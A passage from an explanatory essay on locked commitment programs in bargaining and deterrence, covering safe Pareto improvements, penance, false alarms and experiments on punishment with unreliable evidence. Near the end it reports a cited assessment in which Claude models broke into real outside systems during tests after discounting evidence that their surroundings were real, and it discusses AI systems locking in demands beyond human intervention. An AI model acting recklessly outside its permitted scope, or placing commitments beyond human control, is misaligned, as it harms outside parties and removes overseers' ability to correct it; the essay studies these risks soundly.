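A player can safely add these outcomes because they give the other side no more than it would get by giving in completely, so the other side has no reason to hold out for them. A more generous offer might lead the other side to withdraw the outcomes that the player likes best. The theorem also requires that the shared rule never makes anyone worse off when the players add outcomes that both like at least as much as the rule's current choice.

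The floor can be very low. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describe two countries that can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each 50 on average. Every division is efficient, including one that gives a country nothing, so each country's floor is 0. The programs would spare both countries the war but might leave either country no better off than if it had surrendered the whole territory.

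DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that their assumptions don't guarantee more than this. Even if the programs renegotiate over many rounds and both players gain in every round, the players can end up barely above the floor. This happens when each player expects the other to offer nearly everything in the last round and therefore concedes very little.

### Who would punish an offer to renegotiate?

These results assume that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. For Proposition 2, a player must believe that if the two programs fail to agree on a replacement, the other program will respond to the player's program exactly as it would have responded to their default. For Theorem 3, they must also believe that enlarging their set won't lead the other program to withdraw any of its own offers. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend these assumptions by arguing that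 such punishment would be pointless, since a renegotiation program that reaches no agreement behaves just like its default.

Miller and Watson's no-fault disagreement, described earlier, is a similar assumption about failed talks. In Safronov and Strulovici's model, players protect harsh punishments by making anyone who proposes peace worse off. No-fault disagreement excludes this, which is one of the main ways a punishment that hurts both sides can survive.

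A player who relies on deterrence often doesn't need to punish the other program for offering full forgiveness. They can leave full forgiveness out of their own program, and the threat stands. Punishing the offer makes sense only when refusing it isn't enough to preserve the threat.

That could happen if the lock is imperfect, because a standing offer of peace gives the punisher's own side a reason to look for a way around the lock. A player who will face many others might also punish one of them for offering to renegotiate, to discourage the rest from doing the same. And a player who can't read the other program in detail might take that program's willingness to renegotiate as a sign that it will deviate. A player who expects any of these reactions can lose by offering to renegotiate, and Proposition 2 no longer applies to them.

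DiGiovanni considers a version of this last objection in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written later for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Agents might respond only to crude facts about each other, such as whether the other uses SPIs at all, because they fear that responding to finer details would let others exploit them. He also reports a flaw in the programs behind Theorem 3. They offer the floor to any program that renegotiates in this way, however aggressively, so the other side risks little by demanding more. He expects that making the offer conditional would solve this, but says the solution still needs checking.

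### Forgiveness and penance in the running example

DiGiovanni and colleagues don't apply their programs to punishment for breaking an agreement. The application here is the author's own. Suppose two players in the running prisoner's dilemma have locked in grim trigger, and one of them deviates. The default programs would now defect forever, which gives both players 0. But both programs also contain a renegotiation function that replaces this breakdown with something better. At δ = 0.9, the average payoffs are:

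| Replacement for breakdown | Deviator, after deviating | Punisher, after the deviation | Deviator, including the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Full forgiveness | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| One period of penance | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.83 |
| Ten periods of penance | 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.34 |

All three replacements are better for both players than breakdown. As before, full forgiveness removes deterrence and penance doesn't. Ten periods of penance deter almost as strongly as breakdown and give the punisher more than cooperation does. The definition of an SPI doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it takes the players' original strategies as given and requires only that the change make neither player worse off.

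A player who relies on deterrence therefore has good reason to rule out full forgiveness but little reason to rule out all renegotiation. Players who can agree on penance in advance can make it their plan. Renegotiation programs are more useful to players who write their programs separately and might otherwise end up with breakdown as the default.

Theorem 3 gives these players no reason to forgive. In one efficient outcome of this game, one player cooperates forever while the other defects, and the cooperator gets −1. Each player's floor is therefore −1, which is already below the 0 they each get from breakdown.

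The design also gives some protection against opportunists. A program might cooperate with plain grim trigger but defect when it reads a forgiveness clause in the other program. If such a program isn't a renegotiation program, it isn't forgiven. If it is one, step 2 runs its default against plain grim trigger, finds that both would cooperate, and has nothing to forgive. But a player who only expects the other program to forgive can submit a default that defects in the first period against everyone. Step 2 then finds a defection followed by breakdown, and the programs forgive it.

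The main limit on applying the paper to deterrence is that the players submit their programs simultaneously, so one player's willingness to forgive can't change what the other submits. The argument that players lose nothing by being willing to forgive holds the other program fixed. It therefore leaves out the main drawback of forgiveness, which is that it can make the other side more likely to deviate.

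The timing also differs from that of the repeated game studied so far, where the players consider forgiving a deviation only after it has happened. Macé and colleagues note that the underlying game can have many moves. But the programs settle the whole course of play before it begins, so they could cancel the deviation along with the punishment.

### Softening a conflict without changing the incentives

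Making a punishment milder usually weakens deterrence because the gain from deviating stays the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid this in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* by shrinking gains and losses together.

The example is a version of Chicken in which each player dares or swerves. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. The game alone gives player 2 no reason to concede, because swerving always gives player 2 a higher payoff.

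The players agree to play a symbolic version first, for example by writing their moves on paper, and commit to a particular real action and payment for each result. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", then player 1 really dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 pays player 2 an amount worth 3. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. With similar commitments for the other results, every payoff becomes 2.5 plus half the old payoff.

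A collision now gives each player −2 instead of −9, but daring is no more tempting. Compared with swerving, daring now gains 1 instead of 2 if the other player swerves, and loses 5 instead of 10 if the other player dares. Both amounts are halved, so the players should choose as they would have before, and nobody ends up worse off. They don't have to agree on who would have won the original game, and disagreement about that often prevents a settlement.

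The same principle would let players soften a punishment without weakening deterrence, but they need extra value to share. Here, player 2's option to concede provides it by raising the players' total from at most 6 to 8.

### Demands that are already locked

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda starts from the danger that AI systems will lock in incompatible demands. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both might lock in 60% before either discovers the conflict. Either system could instead promise to lower its demand if their demands turned out to be incompatible, but the other might exploit that promise by demanding more.

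An SPI could leave the demands unchanged but make the conflict less destructive. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI system demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep both demands, but if the demands clash, the programs agree that each side will try to seize control without using such a device.

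DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems would probably use SPIs without special encouragement, but he worries that early systems or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. That would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal, a new goal added so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the system originally cared about. If a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the system would still have to follow the rule.

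The agenda leaves open whether the results in DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper hold when one side commits first. Unpublished work suggests that the core argument survives, but DiGiovanni says it needs to be checked more precisely. He also asks how well the assumption about punishment withstands objections, and whether agents need to verify exactly how another program would have behaved in other circumstances. Such verification normally requires revealing strategies or source code, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says may be impractical. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies SPIs that rely instead on promises that others can later tell were broken.

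Another open question bears directly on deterrence. Agents who expect an SPI to soften a conflict may make tougher demands from the start. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that the other side might impose before taking part:

- Participation independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known *beforehand* that the other side wouldn't take part.

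An agent that expects an SPI might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part in it, but would have demanded only 50% had it known there would be no SPI. This agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. The same is true of a player who defects in the first period because they expect forgiveness. DiGiovanni is unsure whether bargaining requires foreknowledge independence, but deterrence seems to require something like it.

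### The reward for committing first

The main reason to lock in a demand early is the advantage of committing first, which Clifton's comparison with Chicken illustrated. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) adds that an AI system can adopt grim trigger much more easily than a person can, because someone only has to change its code.

Agents benefit from committing quickly, but also from thinking longer before they commit. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies severely, but with slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

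Waiting to see the other side's program can also put an agent at a disadvantage. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni gives the example of Bob, who could look at Alice's program before choosing his own. Alice can have her program demand more if Bob looked, because someone who looks first is probably prepared to adapt. Bob might therefore commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict.

A program that lowers its demands whenever they clash with Alice's has the same weakness. Renegotiation programs avoid it by renegotiating only if the other program would have acted the same way against their default. This rules out renegotiating with a program that demands more because the other program is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni also considers whether an agent that wants to move first should ignore every offer of an SPI. He is unconvinced, because it isn't clear why responding to that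 particular information would leave the agent worse off.

Little direct evidence exists on how much moving first is worth to AI agents. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), AI agents negotiated contracts in a board game. Under one type of contract, the agent that opened the talks got about 60% of the negotiated points, even on boards that gave it no other advantage. Under another type, it got close to half. But opening a negotiation is a much weaker move than making a demand that nobody can change.

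The race could also leave people with less control. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that some commitments may be credible only if humans can't intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents.

An agent can lock in a demand early without locking in the worst possible conflict. Suppose one side visibly commits to demanding 60%, so the other can get 40% by giving in. By the author's own reasoning, the program could still replace a war with any outcome that both sides prefer to war, as long as the other side gets less than 40% from it. The other side would then have no reason to refuse the demand in the hope of a better settlement.

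## Does unchangeable code make accidental punishment more dangerous?

A program that nobody can stop may punish someone who has done nothing wrong, because a late payment or a failed sensor can make it record a deviation that never happened. Two players who could still change the program would probably investigate and keep cooperating, but they can't do that once they have locked it.

### What false alarms cost

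How much the players lose depends mainly on the probability of punishment they have locked in. The calculations here are the author's own. Let ε be the false-alarm rate, the chance per period that the program records a deviation although both players cooperated. After any recorded deviation, the program ends cooperation for good with probability p. In the running prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate get 2 today and still have a working relationship tomorrow with probability 1 − εp. Their average payoff V therefore satisfies

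V = 2(1 − δ) + δ(1 − εp)V,

which gives

V = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − εp)).

Without false alarms, V would be 2. At ε = 1% and δ = 0.9, it is 1.99 if p is 6% and 1.83 if p is 100%. Certain punishment costs patient players far more:

| δ | Lowest p that deters | V at that p | V at p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 1.99 | 1.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.51% | 1.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.05% | 1.99 | 0.18 |

When punishment is certain, a false alarm ends cooperation after 100 periods on average, and patient players lose more from this because they care more about later periods. At the lowest p that still deters players from cheating, however, patience makes no difference, because a smaller risk of breakdown is enough to deter patient players and this offsets their larger loss.

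False alarms also weaken deterrence slightly, because they make cooperation less valuable and expose honest players to some of the risk meant for cheats. If the program detects every real deviation, the lowest probability sufficient for deterrence becomes (1 − δ)/(δ(2 − 3ε)). At δ = 0.9, a false-alarm rate of ε = 1% raises it from 5.56% to 5.64%.

Locking a threat does little harm if the players have set it just high enough to deter, but it is dangerous if they never expected to carry it out in full. At δ = 0.9, a threat of certain punishment still deters if the players forgive 94% of the time, and a false alarm then ends cooperation about once in 1,700 periods. If they lock the same threat, a false alarm ends cooperation about once in 100 periods. They should cut the announced probability to about 6% before locking it, because it no longer has to make up for forgiveness.

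A locked program also can't adapt if false alarms turn out to be more common than the players expected. Suppose the true rate is 5% instead of the expected 1%. Certain punishment then reduces V to 1.38, while a 6% chance of punishment leaves it at 1.95. But deterrence now requires at least a 6.01% chance, so the 6% threat narrowly fails. Locking in 8% would have avoided this, and at the expected false-alarm rate it would have lowered the players' payoffs by less than 0.004 per period.

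Milder punishments reduce the losses from these mistakes. If the program destroys a deposit of about 1.1 after each recorded deviation, a player loses about 0.01 per period on average, even if every false alarm hits that player. With one period of penance, the accused loses 3 from a false alarm and the other player gains 1, so the average loss is also about 0.01 per period if both are equally likely to be accused. These average losses are about the same as with a 6% chance of breakdown, but no single accident causes a disastrous loss.

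The punisher shouldn't control the record, however, for the same reason that they shouldn't draw lots for penance in private.

### When both players think the alarm is false

If a threat deters all cheating, every alarm is false. Even if some cheating remains, most alarms may be false. For example, if a player cheats in one period in a thousand and the false-alarm rate is 1%, about ten alarms in eleven are false.

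Wilson and Wu (2016) point out in *At-Will Relationships* that partners who can't observe each other's efforts perfectly will eventually enter a punishment even if both always cooperate. Edward Green and Robert Porter built this into a 1984 model of cartels. Firms in the model see the market price but not one another's output, so a fall in demand can look like cheating and set off a price war.

When an alarm is probably false, forgiveness is even more tempting than when alarms are reliable, because neither player has much reason to distrust the other. But if the players forgive every alarm for this reason, a cheater can expect forgiveness too, and cheating will become more common. To deter it, they must sometimes punish someone they believe is innocent. They will find that hard to do if they are free to choose, and unchangeable code removes the choice.

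### How people punish on unreliable evidence

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied this with 339 students at the University of New South Wales, who played in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, every student had 20 tokens and either kept or contributed all of them. Each contribution gave every group member 10 points, so everyone earned 30 if all contributed and 20 if nobody did.

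In half of the treatments, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing in the public record as no contribution. After seeing the record, students in some groups could pay to punish one another. Each point they spent took 3 points from the target under regular punishment and 6 under strong punishment. The averages per round were:

| Punishment available | Contribution, accurate record | Contribution, unreliable record | Net earnings, accurate record | Net earnings, unreliable record |
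|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 4.04 | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Regular | 12.40 | 9.60 | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Strong | 17.61 | 16.04 | 25.45 | 23.48 |

With an unreliable record, regular punishment more than doubled contributions, yet it left students with less than the 20 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. This loss was statistically significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regression, but not in a simple comparison of group averages. Strong punishment left students about as well off as no punishment.

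Strong punishment did better because it deterred more people, so students used it less often. When the record was unreliable, they spent an average of 1.45 points on regular punishment and 0.65 on strong punishment. Regular punishment was expensive because students used it often, and even then not everyone contributed.

It also made punished contributors less likely to contribute in the next round. This effect was weaker when the record had been wrong, perhaps because they could see why the others had punished them.

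The results suggest that players should lock in a threat somewhat above the minimum, because some people don't respond to a threat that is only just sufficient. But the results don't show that severe automatic punishment would be harmless. Under strong punishment, a student with a bad record lost about 10 points on average, although the other two could have taken 60. A locked program set to the maximum would have taken all 60.

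People also hold back in two-player games. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, reports the experiment with mistaken moves that Bigoni and colleagues later reanalysed. The 384 participants saw what the other player had done but not what they had intended. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. The figures below come from the version in which cooperating gave the other player four times what it cost.

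| Chance of a mistake | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% |

Many participants said they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how various strategies would have done against the mix of players in the experiment, and found that this patience would have raised scores. With a 1 in 8 chance of a mistake, grim trigger would have earned 24.0 points per game, about 19% less than the 29.7 earned by tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Always defecting would have earned 21.0.

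FORRT's database entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication, which succeeded. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) also found that people used more lenient strategies when they saw each other's past actions imperfectly. Participants still cooperated, and the change in strategies reduced the damage from the unreliable information.

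Theoretical work also supports forgiveness when mistakes are possible. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2018) studies populations in which strategies spread if they earn more than average. It proves that when players are patient and mistakes are rare, grim trigger and other unforgiving strategies can't reliably resist even small invasions by other strategies. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which players can revise their choices until a deadline. It introduces a strategy that retaliates for only part of the remaining time and, in simulations, copes with errors much better than grim trigger.

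### Why published leniency is easy to exploit

Tit-for-two-tats never punishes a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating, because that player never defects twice in a row. This weakness matters more for programs than for people. In the running example at δ = 0.9, the alternating player would average 2.53 instead of 2, and the victim would average 0.42 (author's calculation).

Fudenberg and colleagues found almost no sign that participants took advantage of one another's leniency in this way. At a mistake rate of 1 in 8, a strategy that defected once at the start and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy that people used, but nobody seems to have adopted it. Unlike those participants, a rival who can read a program knows how many defections it will tolerate.

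Random punishment avoids this problem. A program that has a 6% chance of ending cooperation after each recorded deviation usually doesn't punish, but every recorded deviation carries that risk.

Mistakes can make a lenient punishment rule an equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues examined a version of grim trigger that ends cooperation only after two consecutive rounds in which somebody defected. If players never make mistakes, each can defect once without consequences, so the rule isn't an equilibrium. When mistakes are possible, a deliberate defection leaves the relationship one accident away from permanent breakdown. In the game with the highest benefit from cooperation, that risk makes the rule an equilibrium when the error rate is between about 3.3% and 27.8%.

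### Retaliation by machine

The Soviet Union came close to building an automatic punishment for nuclear attack. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to guarantee a counterattack even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. According to *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, the Soviet military considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

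In the version Hoffman describes, the leadership had to activate the system during a crisis. Officers in a deep bunker could then act only if they had lost contact with the leadership and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. If they did, rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. It is less clear how free the officers would have been to refuse.

A false alarm in 1983 shows why the human role might matter. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov's job was to report attacks, not to respond to them, so nobody knows what his superiors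 would have done if he had told them the attack was real.

Perimeter was not yet in service, and a satellite warning alone would not have met its conditions, because it also required evidence of nuclear explosions. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, later argued that it made accidental war less likely. Leaders who received an uncertain warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Without it, they might have felt they had to launch before their missiles were destroyed.

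An automatic response can therefore reduce the danger of false alarms if it lets people wait for better evidence. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it did little to deter anyone who didn't know about it.

A program that relies on an AI system's judgement could also mistake a real event for a test, or the reverse. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These models were not in charge of any punishment, but the same error would be much harder to correct if a locked program acted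 on their conclusions.

After President Trump met President Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

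Human control could mean anything from Petrov's reporting role to the power to cancel retaliation. A person with that power can stop an accidental punishment but might also stop a deserved one, and an attacker may count on that.

### Contrition and generosity

Two programs that copy each other's last move can't recover from a single mistake. If the first defects by accident, the second defects in the next round, the first defects in the round after that, and so on. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares several ways to stop this. A generous program sometimes leaves a defection unpunished. A contrite program accepts punishment for its own mistaken defection without retaliating.

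They found that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to mistakes, but that contrition worked even better against players who had, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

In *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) describe contrition using each player's standing. A player keeps a good standing by cooperating, or by defecting while in good standing against someone in bad standing. Any other defection leads to a bad standing. A contrite player defects only when they are in good standing and the other player is not.

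After an accidental defection, two contrite players make the same moves as in one period of penance, and both are then in good standing again.

Contrition repairs mistakes in what a player does, but Boerlijst and colleagues show that it can fail when a player is mistaken about what the other has done. If one player wrongly believes the other is in bad standing, that player defects and thinks it justified. The other sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, and the cycle can continue.

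A false alarm is a mistake of this second sort, but locked programs can avoid the feud if they share one record, a protection that programs with separate sensors lack. If the record says that player 1 defected, both programs can treat player 1 as owing penance, even if the record is wrong. Player 1 is punished unfairly for one period, and then cooperation resumes.

Boerlijst and colleagues also found a strategy that withstands both kinds of mistake, which they call Prudent Pavlov. It is a modified version of Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates only if both players made the same choice in the previous round.

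Plain Pavlov has a mixed record. Wu and Axelrod conclude that it is not robust. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that it can resist invasion by any combination of strategies when players are patient and mistakes are rare enough. Fudenberg and colleagues found no evidence that people used it, and calculated that it would have done poorly in every version of their experiment. These findings differ partly because Pavlov was tested against different opponents, which is a problem for anyone who has to lock in a strategy before knowing whom it will face.

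### Better evidence

Generosity and contrition soften every punishment, whether or not the deviation was real. To soften only undeserved punishments, a program needs evidence that distinguishes accidents from cheating.

The false-alarm model gives a measure of what such evidence is worth. Let d be the chance that the program detects a real deviation. At the lowest p that deters, the average payoff from cooperating is

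V = 2 − ε/(d − ε).

This calculation for the running example is again the author's own. Suppose a detector catches 90% of deviations and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The loss from false alarms is then about 0.011 per period. If the program acts only when two such detectors both flag a deviation, and their errors are independent, it catches 81% of deviations and has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The loss falls to about 0.00012, roughly a ninetieth as much. At δ = 0.9, the players need to raise p only from 6.3% to 6.9% to make up for the additional missed deviations.

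A second detector adds much less if it fails for the same reason as the first. If both rely on one faulty clock, the second alarm provides little new information.

More patience doesn't reduce the loss either, since δ doesn't appear in the formula. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) studies the relationship between patience and evidence much more generally. It proves a limit on how strong the players' incentives can be, which depends on discounting, the precision of the monitoring and how much payoffs vary while everyone keeps to the plan.

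In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested whether people cooperate more when they can get proof of cheating. They analysed the choices of 136 students in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, both players saw a signal about each player's choice, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time.

In one version, the errors were independent, so a bad signal did not prove that anyone had defected. In the other, the two signals were always identical if both players had made the same choice, so different signals proved that one had cooperated and the other had defected. When only one player defected, the signals differed 68% of the time. In the running example at δ = 0.9, a locked program that punished only when the signals differed would need p to be about 8.2%, and would never punish two players who had both cooperated.

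Students cooperated 78% of the time when proof was available and 79% of the time when it wasn't, although theory predicted more cooperation with proof. They understood the signals reasonably well. An estimated 40% used a form of grim trigger and another 16% a form of tit-for-tat, both of which reacted to mismatched signals.

But proof of cheating also made students less lenient. After cooperating and seeing a good signal about themselves and a bad one about their partner, students kept cooperating 33% of the time when this combination proved cheating and 79% of the time when it might have been an error. Some students did cheat, and many of their partners then stopped cooperating permanently. Cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds when proof was available and by 9 when it wasn't.

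Better evidence may not help much if the players respond to it with unlimited punishment. A locked program could use the same evidence to impose a limited penalty and then return to cooperation.

A program can also learn how its partner normally behaves and treat an isolated departure from that pattern as a possible accident, as Au and Nau (2006) propose in *Is it Accidental or Intentional*. This works best when the partner is predictable. However, a partner who knows about the test can build up a reliable record and then cheat only as often as accidents would occur.

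### Pleading accident

A cheat who can escape punishment by claiming the cheating was an accident will do so. The false-alarm model shows when such claims are still worth considering.

Suppose a program detects every deviation and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the players add an appeal that clears half of the accused, guilty or innocent. To keep the same deterrence, they have to double the announced probability of punishment. The appeal then achieves nothing, because just as many innocent people are punished as before.

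Suppose that the appeal clears 90% of the innocent and only 10% of the guilty. At δ = 0.9, the players have to raise p only from 5.6% to 6.2%, and the loss from false alarms falls by almost nine tenths. An appeal is useful only if innocent people win it more often than cheats do. An appeal that rests only on the accused's word rarely meets this condition, because cheats can say the same things as innocent people.

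The other player's testimony may not help either. Permanent breakdown hurts the victim too, so the victim has a reason to support a false plea of accident. If both players could cancel the punishment by agreeing to the plea, the lock would no longer prevent renegotiation. Under penance, the punisher benefits from the punishment and will contest the plea whether or not it is true, so somebody else has to decide.

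Wilson and Wu's experiment shows how much this decision can matter. In their game, a joint project succeeds 98% of the time if both partners work hard, 50% if one does and 10% if neither does. The partners see only whether the project succeeded. Either can end the partnership permanently, which rules out forgiveness.

Wilson and Wu varied which partner received more money after a partnership ended. When the partner who ended it received more, the vast majority of participants did so at the first opportunity. When the other partner received more, participants ended fewer partnerships but more often punished each other by staying and defecting, and those who started defecting were less likely to cooperate again. Results were best when an arbitrator gave more to whichever partner had been more cooperative. Participants then cooperated at very high rates and were lenient when a project failed.

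The same choice arises when a program seizes a deposit. Paying it to the person who reports the deviation invites false reports, while an arbitrator protects the innocent only if the arbitrator can tell who is at fault. Deciding as a group may also help. Ambrus and Greiner (2015), in *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, found that groups cooperated and earned more when they punished by majority vote than when each member could punish alone, even when contributions were hard to observe. Voting helped mainly by preventing people from punishing contributors. But two players can't form a majority against each other, so they would have to bring in outsiders.

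An appeal also takes time, and a delayed penalty deters less. In the running example at δ = 0.9, waiting another ten periods for an appeal raises the deposit needed from 1.11 to about 3.19. The delay matters less when players are more patient. At δ = 0.99, it raises the deposit only from 1.01 to 1.12.

The delay also leaves time to undo the penalty, as it did with The DAO. During an appeal, the deviator can try to bribe the other player, pressure the arbitrator or look for a way around the lock. The players can reduce this risk by agreeing on the admissible evidence and the deadline before they lock the program, and by choosing an arbitrator who has no stake in the result. They must also decide what happens if the arbitrator never answers. A cheat has a reason to block the reply if silence cancels the punishment, but if silence confirms it, an innocent player can be punished because of a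 broken connection.
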